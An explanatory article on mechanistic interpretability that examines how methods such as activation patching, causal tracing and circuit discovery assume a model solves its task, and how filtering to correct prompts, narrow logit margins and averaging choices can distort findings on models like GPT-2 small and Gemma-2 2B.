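# Interpretability methods that assume the model solves its task

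## What does it mean to assume that a model solved its task?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by working out what each of its internal parts contributes. In most studies, researchers choose a task that a language model can do, write many prompts for it, and look for the parts of the network that produce the answer. Researchers developed many of the standard methods on tasks that the models performed almost perfectly, and several steps in those methods rely on that success. These steps become hard to interpret when a model has partial competence, meaning that it answers some of a task's prompts correctly and others wrongly, or answers correctly by a narrow margin.

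### Basic concepts

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms information at each position separately. Heads and MLPs read from the residual stream and add their outputs back to it. The model computes the logits from the final state of the residual stream.

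A much-studied example is indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs this task. They chose IOI partly because a simple algorithm solves it: list the names in the sentence, remove any that occur more than once, and output the one that remains.

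Their main measure was the margin, or logit difference, which is the model's logit for the right answer minus its logit for a chosen wrong one, here "John". A negative margin means the model gives the wrong name a higher probability. Over 100,000 prompts, the margin averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The ratio of the two probabilities grows exponentially with the margin, so a margin of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", while a margin of 0.1 makes it only about 1.1 times as probable.

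To find out which components matter, researchers intervene on them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the most common technique, which uses a pair of similar prompts. The clean prompt should elicit the behaviour under study, and the corrupted prompt changes a detail so that the behaviour should not occur. For IOI, the corrupted prompt might replace the second "John" with "Bob", which leaves no repeated name and therefore no right answer. A researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves its activations (the numbers its components output), then runs the clean prompt while overwriting one activation with the corresponding saved one. If the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrinks, that component carried information about the difference between the two prompts. The procedure also works in the other direction, with activations from the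 clean run inserted into the corrupted run.

Ablation is a blunter intervention that removes a component's information by replacing its output with zero, an average, or a value from another prompt. Wang and colleagues found that replacing outputs with zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the usual average value. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names.

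They used these tools to propose a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections meant to be the mechanism for the task. The circuit has 26 attention heads, whose main groups match the steps of the algorithm. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. Researchers judge such a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely it matches the full model, under a chosen measure, when they ablate everything outside it.

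### Where the assumption enters

A study can assume success in its choice of prompts, its metric, its hypothesis about the algorithm, or the way it averages over prompts. A study that avoids the assumption in one of these places can still make it in another.

The assumption is most visible in the choice of prompts, because some studies discard every prompt that the model gets wrong. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) did this to reduce noise and to limit its circuit to components that produce correct answers.

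The assumption is less obvious in the metric. To measure the margin between the right and wrong answers, a researcher must first decide which answer is right, and every component then gets credit for pushing towards it. If GPT-2 small wrongly outputs "John", the heads that produced this output look like obstacles, although they determined what the model did. Even on a task the model almost always gets right, Wang and colleagues found attention heads that consistently lower the logit of the correct name. They speculated that these heads help the model avoid a high loss when it makes a mistake. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that indiscriminately damaging the model may lower the wrong answer's score, which raises the margin and so appears to improve performance.

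Researchers assume that a model solves its task when they hypothesize that it follows a correct procedure. A network that followed the three IOI steps exactly would never choose the repeated name, so the algorithm cannot account for the 0.7% of prompts on which GPT-2 small does. In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) test a similar hypothesis, that models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one, as schoolchildren do. They use causal abstraction, intervening on the algorithm and on the network in matching ways and checking whether the outputs also match. They acknowledge that this approach "presumes the existence of the high-level model" inside the network, and that the algorithm may not exist there in the exact form they give.

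Researchers who average scores across prompts assume something slightly different, that the model uses one mechanism for every prompt. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes how they usually find a circuit. They score each connection on each prompt, average the scores, and keep the top-ranked connections as the circuit. No step tests whether the model uses the same mechanism across the prompts.

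To see what happens when a dataset's examples do not share a mechanism, Rai and colleagues mixed equal parts of two unrelated tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box. They then searched for a single circuit in Meta's Llama-3.1 8B and scored its faithfulness on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a fully ablated one. The mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, so it appeared to explain both tasks well. But the circuit found from addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the circuit found from the boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The search had combined two mechanisms into one circuit, and this could not be seen from the mixed circuit's faithfulness scores.

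The same thing can happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as IOI with two people and with three. Each variant's circuit worked on the other in only 43 pairs; in 86 pairs this held in one direction only, and in 7 it held in neither. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) calls the single-circuit assumption flawed on similar grounds. When GPT-2 small had to match verbs to singular or plural subjects, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits prompt by prompt. It finds that GPT-2's IOI circuits depend heavily on the order of the names, whereas those of Pythia, another small model, respond to lower-level changes in wording.

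*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), however, reports that, on average, 73% of a certain class of task components are the same whether the prompt gives examples or instructions. But that analysis selected attention heads that were consistently active on correctly answered prompts, so it doesn't show how much the two prompt styles have in common when the model errs.

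### Wrong answers, narrow margins and mixed heuristics

Performance can depart from the clean case in three ways, and accuracy registers only one of them.

The simplest way a model can violate this assumption is by giving a wrong answer. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) counts an error whenever the right answer does not have the highest logit in a fixed set of candidates. GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 IOI prompts. A small four-layer transformer did much worse on another standard test case for circuit methods, where it must predict the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function from 14 candidates. It failed on 3,536 of 10,000 prompts, more than a third, even though researchers have published a circuit for this task.

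Even on IOI, near-perfect accuracy depends on the wording. Rai and colleagues measured 98.8% to 99.6% for GPT-2 small on the standard sentences, but 60.8% when the sentence names three people and two of them give something to the third. The three-step algorithm would solve those prompts. Accuracy was 68.4% when they inserted a filler sentence, "Mary was talking on the phone", before the final clause. The algorithm fails there too, because "Mary" now occurs twice and removing repeated names leaves none. Llama-3.1 8B scored 100% on both variants, which suggests that it doesn't use quite this algorithm either.

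A model that prefers the right answer only narrowly departs from the assumption that it solved its task, but accuracy doesn't show this. A model that prefers "Mary" by 0.1 gets the same accuracy score as one that prefers it by 5, but a small disturbance inside the first can reverse its answer, and interpretability methods work largely by disturbing the model. An average margin doesn't reveal the problem either, since a mean of 3.56 is compatible with many prompts near zero and some below it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that errors may be concentrated where margins are small, in which case fragile successes and failures would often lie close together.

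In the remaining departure, the model answers correctly, possibly by a wide margin, but not by a single reliable procedure. It combines heuristics, simple rules that each favour the right answer on some inputs and have no effect or favour a wrong answer on others. Nikankin and colleagues found this in arithmetic. For the prompt "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of all the numbers in that range. That neuron alone can't single out 158, but other neurons respond to other patterns, and the model outputs 158 because enough of them favour it at once. The researchers could assign 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each arithmetic operator to heuristics of this kind. They used only prompts the model had answered correctly, so a perfect score on those prompts was compatible with a collection of partial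 rules.

High accuracy does not show that a model uses a single algorithm, even if the model is a small network trained from scratch on one narrow task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studies modular addition, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. Networks with similar structures learned two qualitatively different algorithms, depending on their width and attention strength, and often ran several imperfect copies of one algorithm in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues for one abstract algorithm, but its survey of earlier work notes that both kinds of circuit can coexist in the same network. These positions may be compatible, since circuits that differ in detail can still fit one more abstract description. Which level of description counts as "the algorithm" is then partly the researcher's choice.

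### How competent is competent enough?

Mueller and colleagues state the usual condition for a meaningful mechanistic analysis, which is that "the model generally should be able to perform the task well". They add that it should also do well on the altered prompts that patching requires, but they set no numerical threshold. Their benchmark covers IOI, two-operand arithmetic, multiple-choice questions that contain their own answer, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). In the table, the figure outside brackets is accuracy when the model generates freely, and the figure in brackets is accuracy when its answer is restricted to the listed options.

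| Model | IOI | Multiple choice | Addition | Subtraction | ARC, easy | ARC, challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.71 (1.00) | 0.92 (0.92) | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 (0.93) | 0.79 (0.79) |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.83 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.79 (0.79) | 0.59 (0.60) |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.99 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.73 (0.73) | 0.58 (0.58) |
| GPT-2 small | 0.92 (1.00) | 0.06 (0.30) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.03 (0.23) | 0.03 (0.23) |

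On IOI, Llama-3.1 8B is right on every prompt when scored on a choice between two names, but wrong on 29% of prompts in free generation. In the two-way choice, "Mary" only has to score higher than "John". In free generation, it has to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, including "the" and "a", which are also reasonable ways to continue "John gave an apple to". Accuracy on the two-way choice can therefore never be lower than accuracy in free generation. Wang and colleagues had already found that GPT-2 small almost always ranked the right name above the wrong one, yet gave the right name an average probability of only 49%.

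Scoring among candidates can also give a model with no ability a score well above zero. Random guessing among four options scores 0.25 on average, so GPT-2 small's 0.23 on the science questions is no better than chance.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) shows that free generation can depend heavily on an incidental word. GPT-2 small completed 79.7% of the paper's 300 IOI prompts correctly. It failed on 93.3% of the prompts in which the object was "the keys", and on 7.5% of the rest. One plausible reason is that the model continues "the keys to" with "the", as in "the keys to the car". A margin between two names would not detect such a failure, because it compares only "Mary" with "John".

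Mueller and colleagues point out that the two scores suit different methods. A choice among candidates is closer to the margin used in circuit studies, while free generation is closer to what their test of causal abstraction requires. A claim that a model "can do" a task is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the task was scored.

There are good reasons to require some form of competence. GPT-2 small got none of the benchmark's addition prompts right, but a method that keeps a fixed share of the highest-ranked connections would still return an "addition circuit" for it, and that circuit would explain nothing. Patching traces a difference in behaviour between two prompts, so it has nothing to trace if the model responds to both in the same way. Rai and colleagues therefore write that circuit study is "only meaningful for behaviors the model reliably exhibits", and restrict each model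 to tasks on which it has reasonable accuracy.

This argument is convincing for a model that fails completely, but weaker for Gemma-2 2B, which gets 65% of additions and 43% of subtractions right and so is clearly using the numbers in some way. Rai and colleagues themselves included GPT-2 small in their comparison of IOI variants, even on variants where its accuracy fell below 70%. Zhang and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that wrong answers are also behaviour, and that explaining how a model succeeds does not necessarily explain why it fails.

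It matters whether a model's errors are noise or the regular product of some computation. The failures on "the keys" look regular. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the experiment with five random samples of prompts, the failure rate for that object never fell below 75%. They tried to find the cause by removing the internal feature most strongly associated with failure, but accuracy on those prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%.

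## What is lost when only correctly answered prompts are studied?

If Moghadasi and Ghaderi had discarded the prompts that GPT-2 small got wrong, they could not have found the model's difficulty with "the keys". Their percentages imply that 45 of the 300 prompts contained "the keys" and that the model completed only three of them correctly. Filtering would have kept those three among the 239 remaining prompts and removed the other 42, which made up most of the model's 61 errors. They wanted the errors in their data, and chose IOI partly because the model gets some prompts right and others wrong.

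Several influential studies exclude prompts that the model answers incorrectly. The resulting distortion ranges from negligible to severe, depending on how often the model errs and what the researcher wants to claim.

### Who filters, and at what stage

At every stage, Nikankin and colleagues used only prompts that the model had answered correctly. For each arithmetic operation, they used 100 of these prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to evaluate it. They also used such prompts to train and test probes, small classifiers that read a quantity from a network's activations, and to measure the damage from ablating the neurons behind a heuristic. Accuracy in the ablation experiment starts at 100% and cannot rise, so the experiment cannot reveal a neuron whose removal would have corrected a wrong answer.

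The IOI study has been cited as a precedent for studying only correctly answered prompts, but Wang and colleagues describe no such filter. They averaged the margin between the correct and wrong names over all the sentences that their templates generate, including the 0.7% on which GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name. They also used their circuit to design prompts that would make the model fail, inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" so that both names were repeated. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence mentioned John instead. In studying the failures, they noticed that the heads that normally attend to the second "John" also attended to the second "Mary", which their original analysis did not cover.

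*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) is a better precedent. It investigates where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, stores facts such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Its method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs. In the first, the model processes the prompt normally. In the second, the researchers add random noise to the tokens that name the subject, which usually stops the model from giving the right answer. In the third, they repeat the noisy run but restore one internal state to its value from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carried information about the fact.

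Meng and colleagues ran this procedure on 1,000 prompts that they describe as known by the model. To collect them, they let GPT-2 XL continue prompts from their CounterFact dataset and kept a text only if the model named the right answer before any other capitalized word. The noise reduced the right answer's average probability from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring states in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered much of the loss. They concluded that MLPs in those layers recall facts about the subject.

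"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" repeated its causal tracing experiment on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which have 6 billion and 20 billion parameters. It reused the prompts from GPT-2 XL and removed any for which the larger model gave a different answer, so the larger models were tested only on facts that a much smaller model also knew. The traces looked similar across models, but the similarity may not extend to facts that only the larger models know.

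Later researchers treated filtering for correct answers as part of the method. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes causal tracing as a procedure for a "correctly-predicted" pair of prompt and answer.

MIB filters out the model's errors in only one of its two parts. In the part that tests causal abstraction, Mueller and colleagues drop an example if the model errs on the original prompt or on any of the altered prompts used with it. They mention explaining failures as a possible extension. The part that compares methods for finding circuits keeps the errors. Zhang and colleagues counted between 187 and 849 errors in the training data for each of six combinations of model and task, or 4.9% to 41.1% of the examples.

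Keeping errors in the data used to find a circuit does not guarantee that the circuit will explain them. On the harder science questions, Gemma-2 2B answered incorrectly on 38.4% of the examples used to find a circuit. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Filtering out errors therefore can't be the only reason circuits explain successes better than failures.

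Researchers can also filter whole models. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe a competition based on MIB in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. They write that they, like the benchmark's creators, focus on pairs of model and task with at least 75% accuracy. But their results include Gemma-2 2B on addition, where its accuracy is 65% according to MIB.

### How filtering changes the apparent mechanism

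Suppose a model combines two heuristics, A and B, and each is right on 70% of prompts, independently of the other. If the model answers correctly whenever at least one of them is right, it answers 91% of prompts correctly.

| | All 100 prompts | The 91 correct prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Both heuristics right | 49 (49%) | 49 (54%) |
| Only A right | 21 (21%) | 21 (23%) |
| Only B right | 21 (21%) | 21 (23%) |
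| Neither right | 9 (9%) | 0 (0%) |

A researcher who studies only the correct prompts finds that A and B are each right on 70 of 91, or 77%, and overestimates the reliability of both. If the two heuristics were independent, both would be right on 59% of these prompts. Both are right on only 54%, so they appear to be related. B also succeeds on every correct prompt where A fails, which makes it look like a backup for A, although the network contains no such arrangement. The pattern appears because the filter removed the nine prompts on which both heuristics failed. Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox, or collider bias.

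Wang and colleagues found real backups in GPT-2 small: attention heads that copy the right name only when the usual heads are missing. When they ablated all three of the main name-copying heads, the margin fell by just 5%, because other heads took over. This intervention is much better evidence of backups than a pattern of successes among filtered prompts.

The size of the distortion depends on how often the model errs. If each of the two heuristics were right on 40% of prompts, the model would be right on 64%. Among those correct prompts, each heuristic would appear to be 62.5% reliable, and both would be right on 25%, rather than the 39% that independence predicts. If each were right on 99% of prompts, the filter would remove one prompt in 10,000 and change almost nothing. Filtering would therefore have made little difference to the original IOI study, but it could make a large difference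 for Gemma-2 2B on subtraction, where accuracy is 43%.

Real networks add up many contributions, and one correct heuristic is not always enough, but the effect doesn't depend on assuming that it is. If the model takes a majority vote among three independent heuristics, each right on 70% of prompts, it answers 78% of prompts correctly, and each heuristic is right on 81% of the prompts it answers correctly.

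The distortion is most severe when every part has to work, as with the successive steps of an algorithm. Suppose a network needs two steps to succeed to reach the right answer, and each succeeds independently on 70% of prompts. The network then answers 49% of prompts correctly. Both steps succeed on all of those prompts, so studying only them makes each step look perfectly reliable, and the network can appear to follow the algorithm exactly even though it fails to do so on 51% of all prompts.

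### How much data survives

A method that compares prompts loses more data, because the model has to answer all of them correctly. Gemma-2 2B solves 65% of MIB's addition problems, and Mueller and colleagues found the same accuracy on the altered versions. If errors on the two prompts in a pair are independent, both answers are correct in 42% of pairs (0.65 × 0.65). The true share could be anywhere from 30%, if the model never gets both prompts in a pair wrong, to 65%, if it always gets both right or both wrong.

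For addition, losing examples is not a serious problem. MIB's training set has 34,400 prompts, so about 14,500 would remain if 42% were kept. The multiple-choice task has only 110 training examples, so a similar loss would be a serious problem there.

The more important problem is that the pairs left after filtering are easier than the original ones. Suppose that half of all additions are easy and half are hard, and that the model gets 95% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones right, so its average accuracy is again 65%. If a researcher pairs prompts at random, a quarter of the pairs contain two hard additions. After filtering, only 7% do, while the share with two easy additions rises from 25% to 53%. Any mechanism that the model uses mainly for hard additions would almost disappear from the data.

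The filter can also bias results toward the hypothesis being tested. For the science questions, Mueller and colleagues hypothesize that a model first works out the position of the right answer in the list, then retrieves the letter printed there. They test this with altered prompts that move the right answer, replace the letters A to D with random letters, or do both. On the easier questions, Gemma-2 2B scores 79% on the original prompts and 78% when the answer moves, but 57% with random letters and 55% with both changes.

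If the model must answer all four versions of a question correctly, at most 55% of the questions can be kept, and only 19% would be if the errors were independent. On the questions that are kept, the model answers correctly even with unfamiliar letters, as it should if it retrieves whatever letter is printed at the right position. Questions on which it may have relied on the usual A to D are more likely to be excluded, even though they could have provided evidence against that hypothesis.

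### Correct answers can have different causes

Researchers often keep only correctly answered prompts because they want to study a particular ability, such as remembering a fact, but a correct answer is weak evidence of that ability. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned where she was born, or may only associate Swedish-sounding names with Sweden. This example comes from *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024), in which Saynova, Hagström and colleagues examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They judged that the model likely relied on heuristics for 510 of them (42%). For 365 (30%), the subject was so obscure that the model had probably not memorized the fact. The two groups can overlap.

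To separate these cases, Saynova and colleagues built new datasets that sort prompts by how the model seems to reach its answer. They treated an answer as a guess if it did not recur across at least five paraphrases of the question. To test for heuristics, they used made-up names, since a model cannot have memorized facts about people who do not exist. They counted an answer as recall only if it was correct and stable, the subject was well known, and there was no sign of a superficial cue. Some prompts may be in the wrong group because the labels are indirect. For example, they used Wikipedia page views to estimate how well known a subject is.

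Causal tracing identified MLPs in the middle layers as critical for genuine recall, as in the original study, but late MLPs at the last token of the prompt as critical for guesses and heuristics. The original study's average over correct answers had probably combined these processes, and its conclusion about the middle layers fits genuine recall better than it fits correct answers in general.

Meng and colleagues had noticed some of these exceptions among their own examples. When GPT-2 XL predicted where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token was the title "Madame", not the end of the name. In another example, the model seemed to rely on the word "performing" to guess that a musician played the piano. No group of MLPs at the subject's name was decisive there. The filter had kept these prompts because the guesses happened to be right.

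The filter also kept answers to which the model gave a low probability, since the average was only 27%. As with IOI, some of the remaining probability may have gone to other reasonable continuations. But a correctness filter removes only wrong answers, so the data still includes prompts that the model answered correctly by a narrow margin or by using a mixture of heuristics.

### Tests on networks with known circuits

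One way to test a method is to try it on a network whose mechanism is already known. Tracr compiles a short human-written program into a transformer's weights. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small transformers, instead contains networks trained to produce the right outputs and to respond to interventions as a chosen algorithm would. In both cases, researchers know which components form the circuit and can check whether the method finds them.

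Mueller and colleagues trained a network of this kind for MIB. It has six layers with four attention heads each and performs IOI with a simplified version of the circuit from GPT-2 small. They scored each method by how well it ranked the circuit's connections above all others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing should give about 0.5. The best method, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, scored 0.81.

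On the network with the known circuit, patching every connection individually surprisingly scored only 0.28, below the random baseline of 0.44, even though it measures each effect exactly. On GPT-2 small, the same method found the circuits that best matched the full model, with an average gap of 0.02, where 0 is a perfect match and random circuits scored 0.75. By contrast, information flow routes, a method that looks for similar vectors and does not intervene, scored fairly well on the network with the known circuit, at 0.71. But its gap on GPT-2 small was 0.42, while several other methods reached 0.03.

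These comparisons have limits. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may have lowered its score. The two measures also differ, since one measures whether a method finds the right connections and the other measures how well it matches the model's outputs. Even so, success on the specially trained network was a poor predictor of success on GPT-2 small, which does this task almost perfectly. There is even less reason to expect it to predict how well a method works on a model that fails a third of the time.

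Networks built or trained to implement a correct algorithm also can't be used to test the assumption that a model solves its task. Such a network's answer is always the right one, so a method that traces whatever supports the right answer gets the same score as one that traces what the network did. Their scores would differ only on a network that makes mistakes for known reasons. A compiler doesn't require a correct program, so a researcher could compile two unreliable rules into one network and check whether a method finds both and shows when each gives a wrong answer.

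### What a filtered study can support

Filtering out incorrectly answered prompts is justified when the aim is to explain how a model succeeds. Causal tracing, for example, needs a correct answer to start from. If GPT-2 XL doesn't associate the Space Needle with Seattle, adding noise to the prompt cannot destroy that association, and restoring a state cannot recover it.

Filtering out incorrectly answered prompts also makes tests of causal abstraction easier to interpret. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, the prompt is 17 + 25 and the intervention removes the carried one, so the algorithm's answer changes from 42 to 32. Suppose the network answered 43 before the intervention and 33 after it. The intervention would have lowered the answer by 10, as predicted, but the network's output still wouldn't match the algorithm's because of an unrelated error in the last digit.

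A study that keeps only correctly answered prompts can support the claim that certain components contribute to the answer when the model is right. It can also show that a mechanism exists, because removing prompts cannot create a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180. These findings are useful, and for a model that is right 99% of the time, they describe nearly all of its behaviour on the task.

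A study of only correctly answered prompts can't establish how reliable a heuristic is, whether two heuristics work independently, or why the model fails. It is also a weak basis for comparing models. If researchers study each model on the prompts it answered correctly, the comparison mixes differences between the models with differences between the prompts. If they keep only the prompts that every model answered correctly, they compare the models on the easiest part of the task.

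A faithfulness score calculated only from correctly answered prompts does not measure how much of the model's overall performance a circuit explains. Nikankin and colleagues report an average faithfulness of 0.96 and conclude that their circuit "accounts for 96% of the entire model's performance". They calculated this figure from correct prompts only, on which the full model's score is 1.0 by definition. The figure therefore applies to additions and subtractions that the model gets right, and a circuit with the same score could behave very differently from the model on the rest.

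With little extra work, researchers could report what share of prompts the filter removed, run the finished circuit on those prompts, and compare its answers with the model's.

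## What does activation patching measure when the model barely prefers the right answer?

Activation patching results can be hard to interpret when the data include the model's errors. The method compares a model's behaviour on two prompts, and researchers usually report each component's effect as a percentage of the difference in behaviour. If the model barely distinguishes the two prompts, a component with a small effect can get a high percentage. If the difference is in the opposite direction from the one the researcher intended, a component that supports the right answer gets a negative percentage.

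### Patching in both directions

Suppose the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". A researcher can make a corrupted prompt by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", which changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John". On both prompts, the margin is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A model that does the task well has a positive margin on the clean prompt and a negative one on the corrupted prompt.

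Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two kinds of patching, denoising and noising. In denoising, the researcher records the margin on the clean and corrupted prompts, then reruns the corrupted prompt with one component's output replaced by its saved clean value and records the new margin. In noising, the researcher inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run. Denoising tests whether a component's clean value is enough to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether the behaviour depends on that value. A component in a late layer can pass the denoising test while computing little of the behaviour itself, because its clean value already reflects clean inputs from every earlier layer.

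To put different prompts on one scale, researchers usually divide the change by the difference between the clean and corrupted margins, here called the gap:

normalized effect = (patched margin − corrupted margin) / (clean margin − corrupted margin)

In denoising, a patch that changes nothing scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean margin scores 1. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) always normalizes margins this way, and *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applies the same formula to both margins and log probabilities. For noising, researchers can instead put the fall from the clean margin in the numerator. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing models that score the quality of answers, follows this convention, so a score of 1 means the patch removed the model's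 preference entirely.

### Small and negative gaps

The table shows what the formula gives for denoising patches that all raise the logit of "Mary" relative to "John" by a similar amount.

| Clean margin | Corrupted margin | Gap | Change caused by the patch | Normalized effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4.0 | −4.0 | 8.0 | +0.3 | 4% |
| +0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 | +0.3 | 50% |
| −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.2 | −40% |

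If a patch raises the margin by 0.3, it scores 4% when the two runs have margins of +4.0 and −4.0, and the component looks negligible. When the margins are +0.4 and −0.2, the same patch effect scores 50%, and the component looks like half of the mechanism. The 50% is correct, since 0.3 is half of the gap between the runs, and the patch even reverses the model's answer. But it does not show that the component contributed more than the one that scored 4%. The 50% is also much less precise, because an error of 0.1 in the patched margin would move the score by 17 percentage points when the gap is 0.6, but only by about one point when the gap is 8.0.

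When the clean margin is −1.0 and the corrupted margin is −0.5, the model wrongly prefers "John" on the clean prompt, and more strongly than on the corrupted prompt. The patch helps "Mary" but scores −40%, while a patch that hurt "Mary" by the same amount would score +40%. The formula measures movement towards the model's behavior on the clean prompt, which is movement towards the right answer only if the clean margin is higher than the corrupted margin.

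Discarding prompts that the model gets wrong solves only part of this problem. A model can answer the clean prompt correctly with a margin of +0.5 and still have a margin of +1.0 on the corrupted prompt, which makes the gap (clean minus corrupted) negative. If the researcher requires correct answers to both prompts, and the two right answers are opposites, the gap must be positive, but it can still be tiny, as when the margins are +0.1 and −0.1.

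Some recent papers warn about small gaps, but their safeguards vary. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) treats the ratio as undefined when the two margins are equal. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies how models read values from bar charts, reports that none of its examples had a gap below 0.000001. This rules out division by nearly zero, but a change of 0.3 would still score 3,000% if the gap were 0.01. Inflated scores are less of a risk in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), where gaps averaged 10 to 13 logits.

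Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, which studies models that score how likely two passages are to have the same author. They warn that when the gap between scores is near zero, "even tiny score changes produce enormous percentage values". For their main results, they instead counted how often a patched model still ranked the right author's passage above the other. This avoids dividing by the gap, but it ignores any change too small to alter the ranking. They also patched only the examples the model had originally ranked correctly, which excluded 34% to 44% of the hardest group, depending on the model.

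### Averaging over prompts

A researcher who wants one score per component can average the normalized effects of all prompts (the average of the ratios) or divide the average change by the average gap (the ratio of the averages). The two scores can differ widely. For the top two rows of the table, the average of the ratios is 27% and the ratio of the averages is 7%. The patch also helped the right answer in the bottom row, but adding that row lowers the average of the ratios to 5%, while the ratio of the averages rises to 10%.

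An average of ratios counts every prompt equally, so a single small gap can dominate it. Suppose a patch adds 0.2 to the margin on each of 100 prompts, 99 with a gap of 4 and one with a gap of 0.01. The patch scores 5% on each of the 99 and 2,000% on the other, for an average of about 25%. The ratio of averages weights each prompt's ratio in proportion to its gap, so the prompt with a gap of 0.01 has almost no influence and the result is about 5%. A prompt with a negative gap gets a negative weight, which cancels the misleading sign of its ratio.

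*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) averages ratios over 500 pairs and both directions of patching. That is reasonable if every pair has a large gap, but a few pairs with gaps near zero could determine the result. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses a ratio of averages instead, with the average gain from a much larger patch as the denominator. As a check, it draws many new samples from the same prompts, and the denominator stays positive in all of them.

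A check like this is necessary because positive and negative gaps can cancel out. If half of the prompts have a gap of +2.0 and half have a gap of −1.9, the average gap is only 0.05, and a patch that adds 0.2 everywhere scores 400%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which studies harmful behaviour in fine-tuned models, uses a stricter rule and does not report a ratio if the confidence interval for its denominator includes zero. A partly competent model will fail this test on some tasks, and the failure is worth reporting because it means the two sets of prompts do not reliably produce different behaviour.

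### What researchers assume about the two prompts

A large gap shows that the model responds differently to the two prompts, but it may do so for an unintended reason, and it may answer both incorrectly.

Zhang and Nanda tested patching on 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". GPT-2 XL answered 49.0% of the prompts correctly, so it was right on both prompts in at most 49% of the pairs, and in about 24% if its errors were independent. Pairs it got wrong can still be used, because the margin compares only the model's scores for "Paris" and "Rome", and that gap can be large even if its top answer to both prompts is "the". But the patching result then describes the model's preference between two cities, not how it arrived at the word it would have written.

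Researchers also assume that the model uses the detail they changed. Suppose a model guesses where people were born from how their names sound. If the clean prompt is about Astrid Lindgren and the corrupted prompt is about someone with an Italian name who was born in Italy, the model's outputs will differ greatly, and patching will find components that carry information about the sound of the name. A researcher could easily mistake these for where the model stores the fact. If the other person has a Swedish-sounding name but was born in Minnesota, the model will answer "Sweden" to both prompts, leaving almost no difference to trace.

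*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) says the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". This is true even for a competent model. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second mention of the repeated name in IOI, patching found one of the three main heads that copy the right name to the output. When they changed the two names at the start of the sentence, almost every variant of the method found all three.

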